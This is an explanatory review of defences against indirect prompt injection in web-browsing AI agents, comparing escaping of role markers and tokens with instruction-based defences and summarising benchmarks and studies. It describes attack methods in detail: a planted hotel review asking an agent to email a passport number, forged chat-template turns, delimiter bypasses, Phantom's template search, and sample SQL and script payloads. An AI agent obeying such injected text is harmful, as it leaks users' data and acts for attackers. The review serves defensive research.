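# Structural escaping and instruction-based defences against prompt injection in web-browsing AI agents

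## What is prompt injection, and how do the two kinds of defence try to stop it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text and follows instructions in ordinary language. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model acts on it as if the developer or user had written it. With a plain chatbot, the damage is mostly a bad answer. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it send emails, fill in forms or make payments, so a hijacked agent can do those things for the attacker.

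Agents that browse the web are especially exposed to prompt injection because, to do their tasks, they have to read pages where strangers post reviews, comments and advertisements. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator were early examples. Such agents can now book flights and manage calendars on a user's behalf (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026, *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*).

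Two kinds of defence try to stop untrusted text from controlling the agent. Structural defences change the text, or decide which model receives it, before the model that takes actions reads it. Instruction-based defences rely on that model to obey a rule, given in the prompt or learned in training, not to follow instructions that appear in data.

### How a browsing agent works

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, breaks the loop an agent runs in into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user's request. It may fetch background documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and its parameters. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result, called the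 tool output, to the model's context for the next round.

For a browsing agent, the tool is a browser and the tool output is a web page. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a test environment for such agents. The agent receives the page's address, a list of open tabs and the content of the tab in focus. That content can be the page's HTML, represented as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM); a screenshot; or an accessibility tree, a trimmed version of the DOM that lists each relevant element's role, text and properties. The agent replies with one action, such as clicking, typing, scrolling or going to a new address. Each element has a number, so the model can press a button by writing the click command and the button's number. The agent then observes the updated page and chooses its next action.

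The model itself takes in a single sequence of tokens, numbered entries in a fixed vocabulary that stand for words, pieces of words or characters. (A screenshot enters the same sequence as image data.) Before each step the software has to flatten everything it holds into that form. It uses a chat template, a fixed format in which role markers show where a system, user, assistant or tool turn begins or ends. Role markers are usually reserved tokens: vocabulary entries kept for structure, distinct from the ordinary tokens that can spell the same text. Write *s* for the system prompt, *u* for the user's request, *o* for each observed page and *a* for each action. At step *t* the model then has before it

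*s*, *u*, *o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …, *o*ₜ

with a role marker at every joint. From the whole of this it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks tokens one after another until they make up an action. Agents differ in how much history they keep. Some carry the last ten screenshots and some only the present page, and an injection normally lasts as long as the text that carries it stays in the sequence.

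The model receives the web page and the developer's rules in the same input. A program can pass a customer's input to a database separately from the SQL command, but the model has no separate slot for data. Role markers are cues whose meaning the model learned in training, and they can fail. Wang and colleagues attribute the whole vulnerability to this lack of isolation, because untrusted text sits in the same context as trusted text and can imitate it.

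### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that overrides the developer's system prompt. Researchers at first assumed the attacker would always be the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for an attack that places instructions in content an AI system reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The attacker needs no access to the system and only has to put the text somewhere the system is likely to read it.

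In one test, the researchers used the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. The researchers also describe injections that arrive in emails, imported code and images, and a simple version in which the victim copies text from the attacker's site and pastes it into a chatbot. They compare injection to executing untrusted code, because when retrieved text can work as an instruction, reading a page is close to running a stranger's program.

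Direct and indirect injection also differ in whom they harm. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get around the limits set by a model's designer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" only for cases where a bad actor turns the system away from what the *user* wants. By that definition, only indirect injection really qualifies, and it is the kind that matters for browsing agents.

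### The hotel page

Suppose a traveller asks an AI travel agent to find a quiet hotel in Lisbon for two nights in May, for at most 150 euros a night, and to reserve a room with the details saved in her account. The agent opens a hotel's page on a booking site. The page shows the hotel's name, photographs, the price, the cancellation terms, a reservation button and a dozen guest reviews. The hotel and the booking site supplied everything except the reviews.

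One reviewer has written two sentences about the breakfast and then a request aimed at AI assistants. The reviewer words the request as a notice from the booking system, claiming that no reservation can go through until the assistant has sent the guest's name and passport number to an outside email address. A human reader would ignore it. The agent has those details and a tool that sends messages, and the attack succeeds if it sends the details to that address.

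The case is plausible. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar one, in which a user asks a health app for reviews of a dentist and a planted review contains an instruction to schedule an appointment. The attacker there controls only the text of the review, not the reviewer's name or the rating. The attacker on the hotel page is similarly limited, and can fill in a review box but cannot move the reserve button or change the price.

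The passport request attacks the agent's control flow, meaning which actions it takes. A subtler review could instead attack the data flow, meaning the values that go into those actions, and a defence may protect only one of the two. If the review got the agent to rank this hotel first, the agent would still search, compare and reserve as the traveller asked, but it would reserve the attacker's hotel. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes almost the same case, a hotel listing that gets the agent to recommend it, as an attack that would still work even if a planning model handed each tool call to an isolated agent.

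An agent can't treat every instruction on a page as hostile, because some tasks require it to follow them. The hotel may ask guests who arrive after ten in the evening to enter their arrival time in a box, and the traveller wants her agent to do so. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent. They criticise existing benchmarks for mostly using tasks that the prompt specifies in full, which favours any defence that simply blocks page content.

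### Sorting the defences

What a defence changes is the easiest thing to sort it by. The last column below gives the assumption on which each one leans.

| Defence | Family | What it changes | It works only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaping | Structural | Characters or tokens that could pass for a boundary marker | the attack needs a forged marker |
| Marking | Structural | The wrapping or encoding of untrusted text | the model treats the mark as a sign of low authority |
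| Sanitising | Structural | Suspected instructions, which it removes or rewrites | a filter or second model recognises them |
| Masking | Structural | Untrusted parts of the page, which it replaces with labelled placeholders | somebody has drawn the line between trusted and untrusted correctly |
| Prompt rule | Instruction-based | The prompt, by adding a rule and sometimes reminders | the model obeys the rule over the injected text |
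| Trained rule | Instruction-based | The model's weights | the training carries over to attacks it did not include |

Escaping is the narrowest of the structural defences. It leaves the wording of the passport request intact and only stops the reviewer from faking the end of the tool's turn and the start of someone else's. Masking is the most drastic, because the acting model never reads the review.

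Published surveys classify defences differently. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six techniques and also groups defences by whether they act before the model processes the data, while it does so, or after it has produced a tool call. Structural defences mostly act before processing, and instruction-based ones mostly during it. Monitors that check finished tool calls and policies that forbid certain calls belong to neither family, but developers can add them to defences of either kind. Detection can serve as an alarm, by halting the agent, or as a form of sanitising, by removing the suspicious passage and letting the agent continue.

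Spotlighting, which Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, belongs to both families because it marks or encodes untrusted text and tells the model what the mark means. In the version that Debenedetti and colleagues built, special delimiters surround every tool output and the prompt instructs the model to ignore instructions between them. The model needs the instruction to know what the delimiters mean, and the instruction needs the delimiters to identify the untrusted text. The literature therefore labels such defences inconsistently. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, describes its own typed delimiters as "purely *structural*" because they leave the user's prompt and the observed content unchanged, but it groups them with hardened prompts as in-context steering.

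"Sanitising" causes more trouble, since different writers use the word for quite different operations:

- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for stripping *or escaping* HTML, markdown and instruction-like patterns, which runs two of the defences in the table together.
- In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) "input sanitization" is a scan for suspicious markers and phrases. If the scan finds any, the agent should stop and ask the user, and the protocol expressly forbids cleaning the text silently and continuing.
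- *CausalArmor* (2026) means costly modules that process tool output before the agent uses it, and proposes running them only when an untrusted passage seems to be driving the agent's next action.
- Nikolić and colleagues speak of "content-sanitized HTML", from which a model has to work out where the trusted parts of a page end by looking at structure alone.

In the narrow sense, sanitising means removing or rewriting suspected instructions in tool output, usually with a second model. The rewriter in *INFUSE* is a clear example. It is prompted to output only neutral, factual information and to keep code, file paths and numbers word for word. The other operations on the list are better called escaping, detection or redaction, because a result for one operation is not evidence about the others.

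### Attack success, utility, and static and adaptive attacks

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If testers show the agent 200 poisoned hotel pages and it sends the passport number on 30 of them, the ASR is 15%. An agent can get an ASR of zero by refusing to open any page, so testers also report utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack present.

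Debenedetti and colleagues measure utility with and without an attack. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent solves the user's task without causing any side effect the attacker wanted. An agent that reserves the right room but also emails the passport number therefore fails. Other testers check only whether the user's goal was achieved, so they would give the same run full credit for utility.

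A static attack is a fixed text written without regard to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that particular defence. In the hotel case, a static attacker pastes the same review onto a thousand listings. An adaptive attacker finds out that the travel agent wraps reviews in tags, gets an account with the same product, puts up their own listing and rewrites the review until it works. An attack can use heavy computation without being adaptive, and Nasr and colleagues object that defence papers often run a generic search algorithm from earlier work unchanged.

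Researchers disagree about which attacker a test should assume. Ji and colleagues evaluate defences mainly with template attacks, which place the malicious request inside stock wording. They call this reasonable because real attackers tend to have little computing power and little knowledge of the system, though they also design adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues follow the custom in cryptography and assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample resources. Ji and colleagues may well be right about the typical attacker, but it seems unwise to rely on attackers' ignorance, because anyone can practise on a publicly sold agent and a text that works once can be placed on many pages.

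### Four test suites

*AgentDojo* simulates office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel booking. The agent calls tools, and some of the results contain injected instructions. The benchmark pairs 97 user tasks with attacker goals from the same setting, which gives 629 security cases. In the travel suite, for example, one attacker goal is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. After each run, code inspects the state of the simulated world to check whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided an LLM judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs, presumably because the suite has grown, so scores from different years may not cover the same cases.

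*InjecAgent* pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each test begins after a tool has returned the poisoned text, so the agent does not have to work through a task first. The attack succeeds if the agent then calls the harmful tool. To steal data, the agent must make two calls, one to fetch the data and one to send it, and GPT-4 simulates the first tool's reply. The main attack success rate that Zhan and colleagues report excludes malformed replies, so for a model that often breaks format, it can be well above the rate across all attempts.

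*WebArena* contains no attacks and measures only utility. It has 812 tasks on working imitations of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Zhou and colleagues use programs to check whether the site ended up in the right state or the answer matches a reference, and GPT-4 to judge loosely worded answers. People completed 78% of the tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025) takes the shortfall as a sign that many of the tasks are impossible, and uses a checked subset of 165.

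*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) puts attacks into this kind of environment. It argues that earlier tests of web agents used unrealistic scenarios, gave the attacker too much power or looked at isolated steps. Its attacker can only write posts, issues and comments on copies of Reddit and GitLab. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on Reddit, each paired with two harmless user tasks. *WASP* plants each attack in two ways, as plain text on the page or inside a link's address, which brings the total to 84 cases, 48 on GitLab and 36 on Reddit. The end-to-end success rate counts runs in which the site's final state matches the attacker's goal. The intermediate success rate counts runs in which an LLM judge finds that the agent left the user's task, whether or not it finished the attacker's.

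*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) counts 168 cases in the original suite, exactly twice as many, probably because *WASP* also has two wordings for each attack, one that mentions the user's task and one that does not, and the smaller count covers only the first. The attacks are static in either case, and *ceLLMate* (2025), a proposal for sandboxing browser agents, criticises the benchmark for this.

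## Why does escaping stop SQL injection, and how much of that carries over to language models?

Databases and web browsers could treat data as commands long before language models had the same problem, and programmers developed fixes that work, including escaping. Escaping depends on features of databases and browsers that a language model may lack.

### A quotation mark in a name field

Suppose a website lets customers look up their account balance by name. Its code writes a query in SQL, the language in which most databases take commands, and pastes the customer's name between two quotation marks:

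```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'
```

The database passes the query to a parser, a program that applies SQL's grammar to sort the characters into commands, names and values. Under that grammar one quotation mark opens a piece of text and the next one closes it. Now a visitor types `tom' or '1'='1` into the name field, an example from OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide by a non-profit group that works on software security. The query becomes:

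```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The parser takes the quotation mark after "tom" as the end of the name and reads the rest as a second condition. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the database returns everybody's balance. (A customer called O'Brien would also break the query, though he would only get an error.)

Escaping relies on a rule in SQL's grammar. To include a quotation mark in a text, PostgreSQL users write it twice, as in `'Dianne''s horse'`. So the website doubles every quotation mark the visitor types, and the name arrives as `'tom'' or ''1''=''1'`. The parser reads the whole input as one text with no command in it, and the database looks for a customer with that name.

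With parameterised queries, the website instead sends the command and the name separately. The command has a placeholder, such as `$1`, where the name belongs, so the server can parse it before the name arrives. The name then goes into a slot in a finished structure, so nothing in it can turn into a command. PostgreSQL's *Command Execution Functions* gives the main advantage of parameterised queries as avoiding "tedious and error-prone quoting and escaping".

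Escaping is weaker because the code that escapes and the parser that reads the result must agree about every character. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (February 2025) reports that the database's own escaping functions failed to neutralise quotation marks in wrongly encoded text, which allowed SQL injection when a program passed the result to PostgreSQL's command-line tool. OWASP calls escaping "frail" and strongly discourages it as a main defence.

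Parameterised queries have limits too. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so when a visitor's choice affects those names, programmers have to check it against a list of allowed ones. Placeholders also prevent input from changing the command, but they don't stop a visitor from typing in somebody else's account number. If the application has permission to look up that account, the query will run as the programmer wrote it.

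### A script tag in a comment

Web pages have a similar weakness, called cross-site scripting. A site that prints readers' comments puts each one between tags, the bracketed codes that tell a browser how to treat the text. If a reader submits `<script>alert(1)</script>`, the browser's parser recognises the tag, and the browser runs what follows as a program on the computer of anyone who views the comment. This script only opens a message box, but an attacker's script could take over an account.

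OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends replacing five characters with codes that the browser displays as those characters. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`, so the browser displays a `<script>` tag as text instead of running it. The right replacement depends on where the text is inserted, because browsers parse HTML, JavaScript, CSS and URLs differently. HTML codes do not make text safe inside a JavaScript event handler, because the browser decodes them before it interprets the JavaScript. The closest equivalent to a parameterised query is the `textContent` property, which inserts text into the page without parsing it as HTML.

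A careful booking site already escapes its guest reviews. Escaping leaves the passport request on the hotel page unchanged because the request is ordinary prose with no brackets.

### The argument that escaping does not carry over

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published the main statement of the argument in December 2025. Its technical director for platforms research, who signs himself David C, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that security professionals were misunderstanding prompt injection by treating it as a relative of SQL injection. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

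1. Escaping works because a parser with a fixed grammar decides what is code.
2. A language model has no such parser.
3. A command in English needs no special character.
4. So escaping can protect the marker at the edge of untrusted text, but it cannot stop the model from obeying the text inside.

As the database and browser examples show, a fixed grammar gives the defender a short list of characters to neutralise, and the parser treats them the same way every time. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on agents that query databases, likewise argues that syntactic remedies are enough for SQL because a well-defined parser processes it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) conclude from the history of such flaws, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, that fixing the structure of the query before adding the data ended SQL injection,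 which better recognition of malicious queries had not done.

A database engine carries out instructions and stores data as different operations, whereas a language model predicts from both in the same way. David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) traces the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another, because attention does not distinguish instructions from untrusted data.

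In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", wished for a version of the model that would take instructions and data separately, as a parameterised query does. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that injections in the input field still worked. Presumably the software joined the two fields into one sequence before passing them to the model. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that the idea was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with current architectures.

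Willison also tested whether an attack needs special characters. A course made in partnership with OpenAI had advised developers to put untrusted text between delimiters, and Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, got past them by including the delimiter in his text. He acknowledged that developers could block this by stripping out delimiters or choosing random ones, so he wrote a second attack without any. It gave a fake finished summary, labelled as a summary, and then asked for a poem, which the model wrote. The label did imitate some structure, but nobody can list every phrase that might suggest a task is over, so developers have no definite set of strings to escape. Willison's tests were single successes against early models. They show that such attacks are possible but don't measure how often they work now.

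*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) examines chatbots that turn a user's request into SQL and run it. A request in ordinary words can lead the model to write a harmful command that is valid SQL, so correct parsing by the database doesn't stop it. Parameterised queries don't help either, because they rely on someone trustworthy having written the command, and here the model wrote it on an attacker's behalf.

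Because a model only predicts tokens, nothing guarantees that it will ignore instructions that arrive as data, though it could still, in principle, give a negligible probability to obeying them. David C says only that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Narisetty and colleagues likewise argue that there is "no guarantee", but reject the claim that defences inside the model always fail.

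The lack of a guarantee matters because attackers can keep trying. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) classifies the outcome of SQL injection as deterministic and that of prompt injection as non-deterministic. Once a programmer has fixed a parser to handle an input safely, it does so every time, while a model that resisted an attack once may follow the same attack later. Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, adds that a protection that worked in 99% of cases would only delay the attacker who finds the remaining 1%, and that developers have to retest with each new version of the model.

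### The telephone network

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher and co-author of the Brodt paper, used telephones to make much the same argument in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could call for free, because the network carried its control signals on the same line as the voices. John Draper found that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the tone. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, much as a developer can choose random delimiters, but people could still forge other signals. In the 1980s, a system called SS7 fixed the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

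Schneier doubts that anyone can yet do the same for a language model, because its usefulness comes from letting what it reads change what it does. The traveller, for example, wants her agent to change its plans when a page shows that the hotel is full. Still, Schneier expects a researcher to find a way to separate the two paths eventually, so he treats the problem as a limit of present systems, which is a weaker claim than David C's "inherently".

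### The confusable deputy

David C proposes comparing prompt injection to the older confused deputy problem instead of to SQL injection. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. The name comes from a story Norm Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, but ordinary users did not. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that an attacker names the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checks that the compiler has permission to write there and lets it overwrite the bills.

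Designers can cure that deputy's confusion with capabilities, which Narisetty and colleagues define as unforgeable tokens that both name an object and grant the right to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and he could not give it one for the billing file because he would not have one. David C argues that a language model, by contrast, is an "inherently confusable deputy", so developers should reduce the risk and the damage instead of hoping for a cure.

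A narrower definition helps to show why the agent's case is harder. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) writes **R** for the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. On its definition an agent is a confused deputy when

(user, target) ∉ **R** but (agent, target) ∈ **R**,

as when an employee with no right to see salaries gets an agent with administrator's access to list them. Checking the user's own permissions prevents that. It would do nothing about the passport request, because the traveller is entitled to see her passport number and to send it to anyone she likes. *Silent Egress* (2026) locates the difference in what is ambiguous. In the classical case the doubt is about whom the deputy serves, whereas the agent has trouble telling what its user intended from what a web page told it to do.

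The practical advice is therefore to restrict what the agent can do, using ordinary software that injected instructions can't override. David C favours a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that reads someone's text keeps only the privileges that person would have. The travel agent could then no longer email the passport number after reading the reviews. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop it from reserving the room, which is the job the traveller gave it. David C accepts that marking untrusted text, a weaker measure, can make attacks harder, but he warns against products advertised as stopping them.

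### Three replies

One reply is that reserved tokens give models a partial grammar. If the software converts page text only into ordinary tokens, a reviewer who types a role marker can't produce a real one, and this protection is as reliable as doubling a quotation mark in SQL. It answers one objection to delimiters in an essay quoted by Willison (2025), that attackers can include them in their own text. It doesn't answer the essay's more basic objection, that no mechanism marks what privileges a token has. Training still determines how much authority the model gives to text in the tool output, even when reserved tokens mark where that output ends.

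Tests of agents can show how much this partial grammar protects them. The tests would have to establish whether real software prevents page text from being encoded as reserved tokens, whether models also respond to imitations of those tokens written in ordinary ones, and how often attacks succeed without any marker. If most successful attacks needed a forged marker, escaping would protect agents far better than the NCSC's argument implies.

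Developers could also train a boundary into the model or build one into its architecture. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in a separate data section, and *ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture so that data tokens and instruction tokens have different internal representations from the first layer onward. David C describes training and marking as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. That description fits *ASIDE* less well, because the model receives a signal of which tokens are data. But the model may not always act on that signal, because how it interprets the signal still depends on learned weights.

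*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines this separation and offers one way to measure it using only the model's output. However, it covers models that answer a single prompt, while a browsing agent reads page after page. A good separation score, or a low success rate for known attacks, would show that the boundary between instructions and data helps. Treating it as a security boundary would call for evidence that it withstands attackers who have studied it, and preferably a proof that it holds.

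The remaining reply is that the comparison has put the parser in the wrong place.

 

A parameterised query works because the server parses the command before it fills in the data. An agent can apply the same idea by having one model fix the plan before any model reads the page, and by treating the page's contents only as values to fill in. Narisetty and colleagues describe two such designs. Dual-LLM, which Willison proposed in 2023, separates the model that acts from the model that reads untrusted text, and CaMeL adds capabilities and an ordinary program that carries out the plan.

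This reply accepts the NCSC's argument and moves the boundary outside the model, where ordinary software can enforce it. David C himself recommends this kind of work. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* also treats prompt injection as a question of where data may flow, but objects that existing designs make developers predict all the data future tasks will need.

Fixing an agent's plan in advance has limits similar to those of parameterised queries. A placeholder cannot stand for a table name, and an agent with a fixed plan cannot easily take its next step from a page, as the hotel's late-arrival instructions require. Protecting a command also does not make the values in it trustworthy, so a review could still influence which hotel the agent reserves. Evaluations should therefore measure how many ordinary tasks an agent can finish under a fixed plan, and how much an attacker can achieve through values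 alone. They should use adaptive attacks, but Narisetty and colleagues note that researchers have tested most of these designs only against static ones.

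## What does escaping role markers and control tokens stop?

How much escaping protects a browsing agent depends on how often an attacker needs to forge a role marker. Since September 2025, several groups have measured how much forged markers raise attack success, with results ranging from almost nothing to more than sixty percentage points. The results differ mostly because the groups tested different models and different ways of writing the marker.

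### Forged turns

Developers increasingly train models to rank the system prompt above user messages, and user messages above tool output. The model distinguishes these sources partly by the role markers in the chat template. In a forged turn, untrusted text imitates those markers so that the text after them looks like a message from the user or the developer.

On the hotel page, the reviewer would write his two sentences about the breakfast, then text resembling the markers that end the tool's turn and start the traveller's, and then the passport request in the traveller's voice. To the model, this would look like a finished page followed by a new order from its own user. An attacker gains more by posing as the user when the model ranks users more firmly above web pages.

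Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured how much forging role markers helps an attacker on six open-weight models, whose templates are public. Their baseline was a plain-text injection with an attention-grabbing opening. The forged version marked that opening as a system message and the attacker's request as a user message. On *AgentDojo*, the plain injection succeeded in 5.18% of cases on average and the forged version in 32.05%. On *InjecAgent*, the averages were 15.13% and 45.90%. The success rate on *AgentDojo* rose from 0.3% to 51.4% for GPT-oss-120b, but only from 6.1% to 19.3% for Grok-2. Chang and colleagues attribute Grok-2's smaller increase to its template, which has little more than a light separator between turns.

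Forged markers also let the attacker invent a whole conversation. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write seven-turn dialogues in which the assistant comes to agree to the attacker's request, and with forged markers these succeeded in 52.33% of *InjecAgent* cases. But persuasion alone accounted for some of that success. On Qwen3-235B, a dialogue with only plain role labels succeeded in 60.9% of *AgentDojo* cases, compared with 54.8% for the single request with forged markers. Escaping reserved tokens would leave the plain dialogue unchanged.

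Attackers do not need to know the exact template either. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Phantom, a program that searches for forged turns that work on models with secret templates. It starts from 78 public templates, generates over 20,000 variants and compresses them into short numerical codes that are easier to search. To score a variant efficiently, Phantom instructs the target model to number its replies, then plants a forged exchange containing the model's supposed reply two. If the model continues with reply three, it has treated the forged exchange as real.

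On *AgentDojo*, Phantom's attacks succeeded in 79.76% of cases on average, compared with 54.09% for the published template of a related open model and 39.86% for a plain-text injection. Deng and colleagues also tested 942 commercial agents and found about 70 vulnerabilities. In one case they placed forged turns in the comment sections of public web pages, which give an attacker about as much access as the hotel's review box. An agent summarising one of the pages gave the researchers control of the cloud desktop it ran on.

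### Escaping the characters

A developer can delete or change the characters that make up a marker before the model reads them. Deng and colleagues tested a filter that strips tag-like markers from tool output. It cut the published template's success rate on Qwen3-Max in *AgentDojo*'s workspace suite from 53.25% to 14.29%. The success rate of Phantom's variants fell less, from 67.53% to 41.56%, and on Qwen-Flash it fell only from 55.84% to 50.00%. A filter needs a list of things to remove, and a search can find spellings that are not on the list. Spotlighting with delimiters did not reduce Phantom's success rate on GPT-4.1, which was 76.62% with the defence and 75.97% without any.

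Some developers get character escaping without thinking about it, from the software that assembles their prompts. Handlebars, for example, fills slots in a text template, and Microsoft's toolkit for LLM applications, Semantic Kernel, supports it for prompts. Handlebars escapes inserted text for HTML if the developer writes the slot with double braces, but inserts it unchanged if the slot has triple braces. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) compared the two across seven families of attack text. Six each use a different style of marker, and the seventh uses none.

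The first measurement, made without a model, was each marker family's survival rate, meaning the share of its markers that escaping leaves unchanged. HTML escaping replaces angle brackets with codes. The markers of ChatML (an OpenAI format), Llama-3 and XML-style tags all depend on angle brackets, so their survival rate is 0.00. Handlebars doesn't escape colons or hash signs, so "Human:", "Assistant:" and Markdown headings have a survival rate of 1.00. For those two families, the attack is the same in double-brace and triple-brace slots. Llama-2 mixes square and angle brackets, and a third of its markers survive.

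Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four models. Each of 16 scenarios had a legitimate task, a secret that the developer's instructions told the model to keep, and a document with an injection in it. The injection asked the model either to abandon the task and print a code, or to reveal the secret. GPT-4o mini gives the clearest results, because it was neither immune nor helpless. These are its attack success rates for the request to print a code:

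| Marker family | Survival rate | Unescaped slot | Escaped slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.00 | 56% | 12% |
| XML-style tags | 0.00 | 94% | 75% |
| ChatML | 0.00 | 15% | 10% |
| Llama-2 | 0.33 | 33% | 0% |
| "Human:" and "Assistant:" | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Markdown headings | 1.00 | 88% | 88% |
| No marker (control) | – | 88% | 90% |

Escaping lowered the success rate only where it changed the markers, as expected from the survival rates. An instruction with no marker (last row) succeeded about nine times in ten, so an attacker faced with the escaped slot could leave the markers out. This would apparently work better than a forged Llama-3 turn in the unescaped slot, though the comparison is rough because each family also came with its own version of the developer's prompt.

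On GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, nearly every attempt to make the model print the code worked in both slots. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate was 0% in both slots for both requests. That model also ignored the bare instruction, so the trials can't show whether escaping adds any protection for it.

Rashidi's study is a small single-author preprint, mostly on older models, and each cell in the table rests on 48 trials of 16 scenarios. The markers reached the models as ordinary text inside a single user message, so the study measured how models react to text that looks like a marker. Rashidi expects escaping to matter more on servers that convert the same characters into real reserved tokens. Deng and colleagues found a similar partial effect on Qwen3-8B. In cases chosen because the forged turn worked, replacing the brackets with HTML codes cut the probability of the attacker's tool call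 from 100% to 46.29%, while deleting the brackets cut it to 0.05%. The encoded tags apparently still looked enough like tags to work about half the time.

Even if the booking site HTML-escapes its guest reviews to protect readers' browsers, the browser turns the codes back into brackets when it builds the page. An agent that reads the page's visible text or its accessibility tree therefore receives the brackets as the reviewer typed them, and the agent's own software has to escape them again before they reach the model.

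### Escaping the tokens

The characters of a role marker can reach a model either as ordinary tokens or as a single reserved token. Before a tokenizer breaks text into ordinary tokens, it searches for strings on a list of added tokens, which includes the role markers, and converts each match into a reserved token. By default it searches the whole prompt, including text from web pages. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested 256 tokenizers of popular open-weight chat models. In every one, a user message containing a matching string produced a reserved token.

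Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, set out to measure how much the reserved token itself is worth to an attacker. (The lead author is not the Zhan of *InjecAgent*, although the experiments use that benchmark.) They placed forged turns in tool output, kept the text identical to the last character, and changed only how the tokenizer encoded it:

- In the reserved condition, each forged marker becomes a reserved token, as it does by default.
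- In the split condition, each forged marker becomes several ordinary tokens, as it would under correct escaping.
- In the matched condition, the markers keep their reserved tokens, but the researchers break up some ordinary words nearby until the prompt has as many tokens as the split one.

The matched condition is there because splitting a marker makes the prompt longer by 7 to 33 tokens, and the unusual sequence might disturb the model by itself. The researchers define the identity gap as

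Δ = ASR(matched) − ASR(split)

The two conditions have the same text and token count, so the gap measures what the attacker gains from the reserved tokens alone. The table gives success rates on 400 *InjecAgent* cases in which the attacker wants the agent to call a harmful tool. The plain-text column covers the same request with the roles named in ordinary words.

| Model | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain text | Identity gap (points) |
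|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |

The matched rates are almost the same as the reserved ones, so the extra tokens barely weakened the attack. For three of the four families, most of the attack's power came from the reserved tokens. On Llama-3.1, the split marker did worse than plain words. Qwen3-8B's results barely changed, and on attacks that steal data its gap was only 0.5 points, compared with 39 to 66 for the others.

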